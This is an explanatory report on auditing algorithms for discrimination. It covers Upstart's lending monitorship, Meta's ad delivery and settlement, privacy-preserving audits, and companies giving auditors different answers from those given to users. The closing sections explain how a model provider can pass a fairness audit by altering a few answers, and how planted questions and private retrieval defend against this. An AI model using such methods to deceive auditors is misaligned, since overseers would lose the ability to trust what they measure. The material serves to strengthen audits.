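The monitor needed to know applicants' race, but federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask for it outside mortgage lending. Upstart supplied estimates made with a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in her neighborhood. The odds that she is Black are then two to one, so the monitor would count her as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one, as Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains.

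This method can hide a gap. Suppose 50 Black and 50 white applicants all have names and addresses that give even odds of being Black or white. If the lender approves 20 of the Black applicants and 30 of the white ones, the true ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.67. But every applicant counts half toward each group, so both groups appear to have a 50% approval rate, and the ratio is 1.00. Most names and addresses are more informative than this, which makes the error smaller. For Native American and multiracial applicants, the estimates were so unreliable that the monitor didn't test for gaps.

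### What the monitor found

Upstart changed its use of college data before the monitor tested anything. It began grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of by test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group, so that these colleges as a whole counted as equal to the others. If graduates earned $40,000 on average at these colleges and $50,000 at the others, a college in the first group at $44,000 would count the same as one in the second at $55,000, because each is 10% above its group's average. Howard qualified for this adjustment because 89% of its students are Black, but New Mexico State didn't because only about 59% of its students are Hispanic.

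The first report, in April 2021, covered this history and the legal background. The second, that November, gave results for applicants from the first three months of the year. The monitor compared approval rates using impact ratios like those in New York's hiring audits, and treated a ratio below 0.90 as serious enough to investigate. Only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

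Black, Hispanic and female applicants also received somewhat higher interest rates, but the gaps stayed below the monitor's threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. That threshold is fairly generous, since an average gap of 1.7 percentage points would pass if interest rates had a standard deviation of 6 points. Although the Center's original complaint was about prices, the gaps in interest rates therefore never triggered a search for a better model, while the approval gap did.

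The monitor also checked whether any variable predicted repayment mainly because it stood in for race, and found none. It couldn't rule out that the model combined harmless variables into a proxy for race. In its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax reached similar conclusions about sex and age, and again found a serious approval gap for Black applicants.

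Because of this gap, the monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative to Upstart's model. Chien and colleagues describe the search for such alternatives as one of the main problems that legal investigators need researchers' help with.

### Two models, nearly equal

The monitor retrained Upstart's model many times with different variables and settings, then measured each version's accuracy and approval gaps. The two sides disagreed about how much less accurate an alternative could acceptably be, and an invented example shows why.

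Model A approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. Model B approves 50% and 46%, a ratio of 0.92. A lender tests both on five batches of past loans that it didn't use to train them, and gets these prediction errors:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 380 | 390 | 400 | 410 | 420 | 400 |
| Model B | 385 | 394 | 405 | 416 | 425 | 405 |

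The monitor asked how far model A's average might move by chance if the lender used other batches. Here the standard error is about 7 points. Model B is only 5 points worse, which is within the range the lender already accepts from model A, so the lender should adopt it.

Upstart instead compared the two models batch by batch. Model B did worse in every batch, by 5, 4, 5, 6 and 5 points. The average difference is 5 points, with a standard error of 0.3, so chance can't explain it. Under Upstart's approach, the lender could keep model A.

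Upstart's comparison is the better way to test whether model B is less accurate, because some batches are harder for both models and the comparison removes that variation. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor's range doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to matter to a business either, since the range shrinks as the number of batches grows. The monitor calculated a range of 10 points with five batches, but estimated that it would be closer to 5 points with the 15 batches Upstart used.

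The monitor's preferred alternative, Model 2, had an error 4.8 points higher than Upstart's model, so it only just passed with the narrower range. It reduced the approval gap for Black applicants and predicted defaults equally well. Borrowers would have accepted 3.7% more loans, earning Upstart more fees, but the expected profit of the banks and investors funding the loans would have fallen by 3.6%. Model 4 would have brought every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was 15.3 points higher and expected profit would have fallen by 12.2%, so the monitor wouldn't have recommended it.

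The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment perfectly, which it doesn't. They also can't account for rejected applicants who would have repaid, because Upstart has no repayment records for them.

In a separate experiment with a simpler model, an alternative did 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This suggests that small differences in accuracy may disappear in practice. But the evidence is weak, because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables.

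A tolerance set in advance would have been easier to defend than either side's approach. Some lenders allow a fixed loss of accuracy, such as 5%, when they look for fairer models. Upstart typically replaced its model for a gain of as little as one point, so it can plausibly say that 4.8 points matter.

### The disagreement

Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the monitor's approach to future models instead of adopting Model 2. Upstart refused, saying this would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, states that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and tests before every model update.

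The monitor warned that lenders would rarely adopt a fairer model if it had to be as accurate as one they had already optimized for accuracy. Even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". The monitor acknowledged that a court might agree with Upstart, because no court had decided a comparable case.

Upstart offered its own method for finding fairer models, but the monitor didn't validate it, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*. Upstart planned to use the method for approval gaps mainly when a group's ratio fell below 0.80. It also proposed offering lower rates to disadvantaged borrowers, whom it would identify by census tract, but LDF and SBPC declined to endorse the plan.

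The groups' promise not to sue ended with the monitorship, but their duty to keep the detailed results confidential continued. The legal basis for a suit has also weakened since then. The monitor relied partly on the CFPB's official commentary on disparate impact in lending, and the bureau rejected that doctrine in 2026.

### What each audit could establish

The Center used 26 quotes to show that the college affected the price for one borrower. It published exact figures, and anyone could have repeated the test. But the Center couldn't tell from the test how many real borrowers paid more, or whether Black borrowers as a group did.

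The monitor could compare approvals and prices across real applicants and build alternative models, which no outsider could have done. But it tested the model only after Upstart had changed its use of college data, and it didn't measure the effect of that change. So neither audit established whether the original college groups had harmed Black borrowers overall. To find out, the monitor would have had to run the old and new versions of the model on the same applicants.

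The outside test still had a large effect for its size. It drew the senators' attention and helped bring about the new college groups and the monitorship.

### Notices, examinations and false applications

Borrowers are unlikely to discover an effect like this on their own. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send notices to rejected applicants, but these usually give no more than four reasons. An applicant who accepts a more expensive loan generally isn't entitled to any. The Howard graduate in the Center's test could have taken the loan at 21.29% without learning that his college mattered. Stewart's proposed test interface could have shown him, but only if the law treated a high price as an adverse decision.

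Government examiners can see much more because they can demand a lender's data, models and internal tests. They generally keep what they find confidential. Under the no-action letter renewed in 2020, the CFPB required Upstart to report significant model changes in advance, supply technical documentation, and test regularly for adverse impact and for accuracy by group. The arrangement depended on Upstart's consent. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables, and the bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart asked the bureau to end the letter, and the bureau agreed.

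Outside testers also risk violating the federal ban on false statements to insured banks, since Upstart's partners include such banks. The Center lowered this risk by requesting quotes without taking out a loan, but the law isn't limited to completed loans. Testers could avoid the problem by submitting only true information, but then they couldn't vary the applicant's college.

### Language models as loan officers

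Researchers can test general language models without these risks because no bank receives the application. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates.

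In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2 model on 70 kinds of decision, including loans, and found a different pattern. Without special instructions, the model tended to favor women and nonwhite people and disfavor people over 60. As in hiring, the direction of the bias depends on the model and the prompt. These models are several generations old, and neither study tested a lender's own system.

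### What regulators do now

The final Upstart report urged regulators to examine lenders' models routinely and to explain how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model. Federal regulators have instead moved away from such tests. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The National Law Review reported the same month that federal agencies were also retreating from cases about redlining, the practice of avoiding minority neighborhoods.

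Upturn's *Across the Field* describes a proposal by Emily Black and colleagues to require lenders, landlords and employers to search for less discriminatory algorithms themselves and use them. Every lender would then face the same dispute that arose over Model 2, so lawmakers would have to say how much accuracy a company may keep at the expense of fairness.

States can still investigate lenders themselves. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that the senators had also questioned in 2020. She alleged that Earnest's model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects.

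## Job, housing and credit advertising: Meta's delivery system

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta, Facebook's owner, decides which of those people see it. Users can't test Meta's decisions because they never learn which ads they weren't shown. Researchers have tested them by buying ads themselves, and their results helped make the case for a federal settlement that changed how Meta delivers housing ads.

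### Two stages of choosing an audience

In the first stage, the advertiser writes the ad, sets a budget and defines an audience, such as all adults in Raleigh or a list of named customers. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, placed housing ads that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". To settle lawsuits over such targeting, Facebook stopped letting advertisers choose audiences for housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code, as Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) recount in *Discrimination through optimization*.

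Those limits don't apply to the second stage. Whenever someone in the audience opens Facebook, the ads aimed at her compete in an auction. Meta ranks them by their total value:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Suppose a trucking company bids $5 per click for a job ad, a shoe store bids $4, and both ads have the same quality score. If Meta predicts that a man would click on either ad 2% of the time, the job ad wins by 10 cents to 8. If it predicts that a woman would click on the shoe ad 2% of the time but on the job ad only 1%, the shoe ad wins by 8 cents to 5. She doesn't see the job ad, even though the company included women in its audience and bid as much for them as for men.

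Nobody has rejected this woman, so Stewart's proposed right to test would not apply, and she has no application to alter. She could open a second account as a man, but the two accounts would take part in different auctions. Amit Datta and colleagues ran a similar test on Google in 2015, according to *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021). Female accounts saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs, but the experiment couldn't show whether Google's algorithm or competition among advertisers caused the difference.

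Advertisers can see more than users can, because Facebook tells them how many people saw an ad, broken down by age, sex and location.

### What $8,500 of ads showed

Ali and colleagues, who included Alan Mislove, a plaintiff in *Sandvig v. Barr*, were the first to show that the second stage alone can skew an ad's audience by race and sex. They spent more than $8,500 on ads as ordinary Facebook advertisers. The ads linked to real websites, so the researchers didn't have to invent any applicants. In each experiment they kept the target audience constant, ran the ads at the same time and changed only one feature.

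In one experiment, researchers varied only the ad's daily budget, from $1 to $50. The share of men among the people who saw the ad fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest, probably because other advertisers compete harder for women, so ads with small budgets lose more of the auctions for them. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach mostly men without anyone intending it.

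The content of an ad mattered more. With the same target audience and bid, some bodybuilding ads were shown to an audience that was over 80% male, and some cosmetics ads to an audience that was over 90% female. Facebook might have learned who would be interested from the first viewers' clicks, or predicted it from the picture. To find out, the researchers made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still showed the stereotypically male and female pictures to significantly different audiences, so its software was probably classifying the pictures itself.

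Measuring race was harder because Facebook doesn't report it. The researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh areas and 400,000 Black voters from areas such as Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh saw the ad, that person was almost certainly white. A second list reversed the areas so the researchers could check whether differences were due to region rather than race. They couldn't infer the race of the about 10% of viewers who were outside all these areas.

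In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs to one that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others with the same targeting and budget reached one that was about 51% Black. HUD had sued Facebook that year, and the company had replied that HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system discriminated.

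These percentages describe a small set of ads, not Facebook's job advertising in general. They also left Facebook a possible defense, because US law lets employers direct job ads to qualified people, and more of the men than the women in the audience may have worked in forestry.

### Separating sex from qualifications

Imana and colleagues dealt with this defense by pairing ads for jobs that require similar qualifications but that men and women hold in different proportions:

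| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% at car dealerships generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62% at jewelry stores generally) |

Someone who can deliver groceries can usually deliver pizza, so a platform that considered only qualifications should show both ads to about the same mix of men and women. The researchers ran the ads in each pair at the same time and to the same audience, so time of day and competition from other advertisers affected both. They ran every pair on three audiences, on both Facebook and LinkedIn, in February 2021. The ads cost close to $5,000, and preparation took several months.

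On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the same direction as the difference between the existing workforces. For example, Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and barely so. An unbiased platform would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result in nine tests at the 5% level.

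The LinkedIn tests were less sensitive. LinkedIn doesn't tell advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers inferred it from the viewers' county, much as Ali and colleagues had inferred race. But LinkedIn hides the location when a county has very few viewers, which removed 31% to 44% of the views in one set of tests. In one comparison, women accounted for 233 of the 474 remaining views for Domino's (49%) and 232 of the 426 for Instacart (54%). The gap is 5.3 percentage points with a standard error of 3.3, so chance could explain it. A test of this size would often miss a real gap of less than about 9 points.

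The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to apply, which would let Facebook argue that the advertiser had requested the skew. When they instead asked Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of the nine comparisons, so at least part of the skew came from Facebook's own choices.

The method depends on the two jobs in each pair being similar. The driver jobs are the most convincing pair, though the 2% figure for Domino's comes from a British pay report and the ads ran in North Carolina. Facebook could more easily argue that an engineer who designs software for Nvidia's chips needs different skills from one at Netflix, or that selling cars differs from selling jewelry.

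### The settlement with the Justice Department

On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department reached a settlement with Meta over housing ads, following a complaint by HUD. A court approved it five days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Meta paid $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum penalty then available under the Fair Housing Act. It also stopped offering housing advertisers its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. A more demanding term required Meta to build a system that reduces racial and other disparities in the delivery of housing ads.

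Meta called this the variance reduction system. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. It compares each group's share of an ad's impressions (the number of times Meta showed the ad) with the group's "eligible" share. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the target audience in the past 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

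variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose an apartment ad has these shares:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 30% | 20% | 45% | 5% |
| Delivered share | 20% | 18% | 57% | 5% |

The differences are 10, 2, 12 and 0 points, so the variance is 12%, the share of impressions Meta would have to move from white users to Black and Hispanic users to match the eligible shares. The system shifts impressions by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid in individual auctions. Meta estimates race with the same surname-and-neighborhood method that Upstart used, but assigns each person to a single group instead of splitting them between groups.

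In January 2023 the two sides agreed on how many housing ads had to stay within each limit:

| Variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The apartment ad above would miss both limits for race, but Meta could still comply if enough other ads met them.

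The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance as an outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse the eligible and delivered impressions for each ad, broken down by group. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and compared the totals with the targets. It had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information about costs. It could do little more than check Meta's arithmetic, a narrower role than that of Relman Colfax, which could retrain Upstart's model.

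### What the targets left out

Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could meet the targets without showing housing ads to more people from disadvantaged groups, because the targets count impressions instead of people. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would each get half the impressions.

The targets also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight. Only 81% of these ads must have a racial variance of 10% or less, so Meta may let the other 19% exceed that limit. If those were the largest ads, most impressions could come from ads over the limit. The researchers estimated the share using a sample of 32,867 political ads from 2024, since Meta publishes data on those. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 79% of the sample's 1.3 billion impressions. Nothing shows that Meta exempted large housing ads, but the targets would allow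 it. The researchers suggest separate targets for small and large ads.

Meta could equalize delivery by showing an ad less often to the favored group without showing it more often to anyone else. Guidehouse didn't check how many people each ad would have reached without the system, so only an outside test could show whether this happened.

### Testing the system from outside

The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Southern California, ran identical ads with and without the system. Meta requires the housing label on real housing ads, so they couldn't run those without it. Instead, they put the label on ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran 36 pairs, and one ad in each pair had the label. At $20 per ad, these tests cost no more than $1,440.

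Without the label, the racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With the label, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the label, so the system had less to correct.

This result is partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the labeled ads. Those ads would look close to the target as long as they resembled one another. But the researchers also checked how many people on their lists had matching Facebook accounts. About 43% of the matched people were Black, close to the estimated 42%, so the circularity probably doesn't account for the result.

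Despite the improvement, the labeled ads on average reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw it less often with the system than without it. The two ads in each pair went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, so competition from other advertisers could have differed. The housing label might also affect delivery in ways unrelated to the system. The hair product ad was meant to attract a skewed audience, so the loss of reach and the price increase might be smaller for a typical apartment ad.

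The researchers then tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Advertisers couldn't normally do this because they don't know users' race, but Meta could, using its own estimates. But doing so would make the use of race more explicit, which could be legally risky given the Justice Department's current view of race-conscious decisions.

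Meta had voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, but without the settlement's targets. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, closer to the 60% to 65% without any label. This was only one ad, tested on three audiences, but it suggests the voluntary version was much weaker than the one for housing. Chien and colleagues also list a complaint in which the group Real Women in Trucking accuses Meta of directing job ads by sex and age.

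According to the Justice Department, court oversight and regular reviews under the agreement ran through June 27, 2026. By then, the department had dropped disparate impact as a theory of liability. Outsiders can still test the system by buying pairs of ads for $40 each. If the housing label no longer reduced the skew, that would suggest Meta had weakened the system or turned it off.

### Letting auditors query the relevance scores

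An auditor who buys ads sees only the result of an auction, which also depends on other advertisers and on who happens to be online. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022) propose "platform-supported auditing", in which approved auditors get access to the relevance scores, the platform's predictions of how likely each user is to respond to an ad or post.

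The auditor would upload an ad and a list of volunteers whose sex, race or other traits she knows. The platform would calculate a score for each volunteer but return only the number of people in each group at each score level. The auditor would then compare the groups' scores. She wouldn't see the platform's code or training data, and she wouldn't have to infer race from where people live.

The main danger here is that the scores reveal private facts about users, whereas in fraud detection it is that criminals learn how to avoid the system. Suppose an auditor uploads an ad for disability services and a list of 1,000 people, and the platform reports that 300 of them have high scores. The auditor then removes Ana from the list and asks again. If the count falls to 299, the auditor knows that Ana's score was high and may guess that she has a disability.

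Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the counts, so that no one person's data can change the probability of any answer by much:

P(answer with Ana) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without Ana)

The same limit applies in the other direction. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and requires more noise. The proposal draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, so it is usually small but occasionally large, and its size averages 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the noise averages 10 people in either direction and exceeds 30 about 5% of the time. The platform might report 294 people with Ana on the list and 309 without her. If the auditor had thought there was a 50% chance that Ana's score was high, the two answers could raise his estimate to 52.5% at most.

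The same noise hides little of the difference between large groups. Suppose 300 of 1,000 qualified women and 360 of 1,000 qualified men have high scores for a job ad. Noise of 10 people in each count would change each percentage by one point, so the auditor would probably still see most of the gap between 30% and 36%.

Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the auditor asked about each list 10,000 times and averaged the answers, the noise would nearly cancel out, and the auditor could work out Ana's score. The platform would therefore have to limit the total ε an auditor can use, which also limits the number of questions.

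### How many volunteers an audit needs

Imana and colleagues calculate how many qualified people an auditor needs in each group to detect unfairness despite the noise:

n ≥ (8 / α²) × ln(3 × groups × score levels / δ)

Here α is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate and δ is the accepted risk of error. With a tolerated gap of 20 percentage points, two groups, 100 score levels and a 5% risk of error, she needs 1,879 people per group, compared with 450 without noise. The difference probably overstates how many more people are needed to protect privacy, because the proof allots half of the permitted error to noise, and noise usually causes much less error than that. With ε at 1, noise would change a share in a group of 450 by about 0.2 percentage points on average.

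A tolerance of 20 points is very large, however. Reducing it to 2 points would require 100 times as many people, or about 188,000 per group. The formula is conservative, so a more efficient test could require fewer, but recruiting enough volunteers could still be difficult.

The example has a more serious flaw, because it compares the groups at each of the 100 score levels separately. Suppose women's scores were spread evenly from 1 to 50 and men's from 51 to 100. Every man would outscore every woman, but each level would contain only 2% of one group and none of the other. The largest gap would be 2 percentage points, so the system would pass. The paper also describes a version that compares the share of each group above a given score, which would show a gap of 100 percentage points at a score of 50.

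### What the auditor would have to trust

The auditor would have to trust that the platform used the same algorithm for the audit as for its real users, and that it reported the counts honestly apart from the noise. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties and the risk to a company's reputation would make cheating unlikely. They cite the consequences Volkswagen faced for violating emissions rules, although Volkswagen cheated despite those risks.

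A company can also blame noise for figures that don't match. Meta adds noise to the data it sends Guidehouse but hasn't told the firm the value of ε, according to Imana and colleagues. If Meta disclosed that ε was 0.1, for example, Guidehouse would know that the chance of noise changing a count by more than 100 is below 1 in 20,000, and could treat a larger discrepancy as a sign of a real problem. The researchers recommend that future settlements require someone to certify that the company has added the noise correctly.

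*P2NIA* (2025) proposes an alternative in which the platform uses differential privacy to create an artificial data set from its records and gives it to the auditor, who measures fairness without querying the model. This avoids the problem of repeated queries, but it requires even more trust in the platform, because the auditor can't submit an unexpected ad to see how the platform responds.

Even if the platform reported its relevance scores truthfully, they wouldn't fully explain who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues found that the budget alone could change the share of men in an audience by more than 10 percentage points. An auditor could also buy ads and compare their audiences with the scores. If men and women had equal scores but the ads reached mostly men, competition from other advertisers might be the cause, or the platform might have given her false scores. She could test the first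 explanation by raising her budget, but to test the second she would need a way to verify the scores.

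## When the audited company answers auditors differently

An auditor who received relevance scores from Meta would have to trust that Meta also used those scores to deliver ads. Every audit that a company knows about raises the same doubt. Relman Colfax tested the data and models that Upstart gave it, and New York's hiring auditors calculate their ratios from records that employers or vendors supply. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect false answers or make lying harder, but most require something auditors can't always get, such as correct answers that the company doesn't know they have.

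### How few answers a company has to change

Let f be the model a company uses for its customers, so that a customer with application x receives the decision f(x). When the company recognizes an auditor, it returns g(x) instead. The company manipulates the audit if f would fail the auditor's test but g passes. It can make g by changing a few of f's answers by hand, so it doesn't need to build a second model.

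Suppose a regulator sends a lender 400 invented applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, and allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between their approval rates. The lender's real model approves 110 men (55%) and 86 women (43%), so the gap is 12 points and the lender should fail. But the lender changes four of its 400 answers (1%), telling the regulator it would approve four women whom its model rejects. The reported approval rate for women rises to 45%, the gap falls to 10 points, and the lender passes.

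Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove that this is the minimum:

changes needed ≥ (true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

In this example, the company would need to change (0.12 − 0.10) × 200 = 4 answers to cheat. An unbalanced sample would require even fewer changes. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, each changed answer would move their approval rate by 2.5 percentage points, so one would be enough.

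Counterfactual tests are vulnerable too. A company that spots two applications differing only in the applicant's sex can give both the same answer.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that regulators usually have to announce their audits. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the company recognizes every query and receives them all at once. Submitting queries one by one makes cheating harder, because the company has to answer each before seeing the rest. The auditor can also use early answers to choose later queries.

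### Volkswagen, Facebook and the Ad Library

The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which didn't involve machine learning. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that recognized the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, which let them observe emissions that the official laboratory test did not measure.

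Facebook's 2020 study is a less clear case. Outside researchers worked with the company to measure how its feed affected political polarization around the US presidential election. Godinot and colleagues list it among cases in which a company changed the algorithm without notice during a study. Facebook had introduced temporary measures against misinformation around the election. Ordinary users received the altered feed too, so Facebook wasn't treating the researchers differently. But the results described a feed that differed from the one people normally saw. The formal definition doesn't cover this problem because it compares users and auditors only at a single moment.

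The third case concerns Meta's Ad Library, a public database of Facebook and Instagram ads that anyone can search by keyword. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in an investigation republished by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). Japanese regulators had been searching the library to see how well Meta was dealing with scam ads, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to keep such ads out of the search results that officials and reporters would see.

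After a few months of this, the staff found fewer than 100 scam ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the verification rule. Meta then built lists of likely search terms for other countries and added the tactic to a "general global playbook". It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already blocked.

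Meta's spokesperson replied that there was nothing misleading about this, because the company had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, and the library's results were technically accurate. But Meta had removed the ads regulators were likely to see, and regulators were using those ads to judge the rest. This could improve their assessment without improving the platforms much. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

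Smalley (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's failures to protect users from scam ads violate the EU's Digital Services Act. The finding focuses on how Meta assessed and reduced the risk. Meta can respond before the final decision, and fines can reach 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### Checking answers the auditor already knows

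An auditor could compare the company's answers with correct answers she has collected herself. For a lender, these might be past loans whose outcomes she knows. For a social media company, they might be posts that a moderator should clearly leave up. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues have the auditor flag the company if its answers differ from the correct ones by more than a set tolerance. She needs some tolerance because an honest company's model also makes mistakes.

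The auditor must keep the labels secret from the company. If the company knows both the labels and the tolerance, it can look for a set of answers that passes the fairness test and stays within the tolerance. The paper proves that if such a set exists, the company can always escape detection. An auditor who uses a well-known public data set therefore gets little protection.

Even secret labels may not expose the lender's false approvals. Suppose the lender's honest model is wrong about 18% of borrowers. In a sample of 400, the auditor would expect 72 errors, give or take about 8 by chance. The four false approvals would add at most four errors, too few to stand out from that variation. If the four women would have repaid, the false approvals would reduce the number of errors.

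That second problem is more serious because it arises when the lender discriminates by misjudging who will repay. If the lender then lies about its decisions, its answers move closer to the truth. The paper's theory leads to the same conclusion. Under its assumptions, the chance of catching a cheating company falls to zero if the correct labels show no gap between groups. The chance rises the more the answers would have to differ from the labels to be fair, and it rises steeply when there are hundreds of labels.

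A better kind of known answer is one that the company has already given. The auditor could submit a few applications as an ordinary customer, write down the decisions, and hide the same applications in the official audit. A different answer would then suggest that the company had switched models, unless it had updated its model in between or its answers are partly random. If the auditor plants k such questions in an audit of n and the company changes m answers, Godinot and colleagues calculate her chance of catching it as:

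1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

Here q is the chance that the company fails to recognize a planted question. If q is 0.8 and the lender changes four of 400 answers, an auditor would catch the lender 4% of the time with five planted questions and 33% of the time with 50. An auditor who can legally submit many questions as a customer has a good defense, but she also has less need for an official audit. In tenant screening, outsiders can't query the score at all, so she would have no planted questions to use.

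*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proposes holding the company to the answers it gave during the audit. The auditor looks for a set of questions whose answers determine the fairness of the whole model. Suppose she knows that a lender approves everyone above some income and rejects everyone else. If it rejects an applicant who earns $39,999 and approves one who earns $40,000, she knows how it would treat every other applicant, and the lender can't change its rule without contradicting one of those answers. But she has to know in advance what type of model the company uses, because a model flexible enough to give any answer to any input could keep its audited answers and treat everyone else differently.

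### Hiding the questions

A company can't alter just the answers an auditor will check if it doesn't know which ones they are. In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, the auditor and the company first agree on a large pool of cases, say 2,000 applications. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then secretly picks 400 cases and retrieves only those answers.

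She does so with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one entry in a database without revealing which. In simplified form, she sends the company 2,000 encrypted numbers, with a 1 in the position of the answer she wants and a 0 everywhere else. The company can't tell which one is the 1. It multiplies each by the answer in the same position and adds up the results without decrypting anything. Every product except one is zero, so when the auditor decrypts the sum, she gets the answer she wanted. One retrieval from a 128-kilobyte database, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond.

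The lender from the earlier example now has to prepare for any sample the auditor might draw. If it changed 20 of the 2,000 answers, the gap in the pool would be exactly 10 points, and the lender would pass only about half the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to shrink the gap to roughly 2.7 points, which would take about 94 changes. It would then have falsified 4.7% of its answers instead of 1%, and an auditor using 50 planted questions would catch it about 85% of the time instead of 33%.

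So the protection comes more from the safety margin the company needs than from the size of the pool. A company willing to accept a 50% chance of failing could falsify the same 1% as before.

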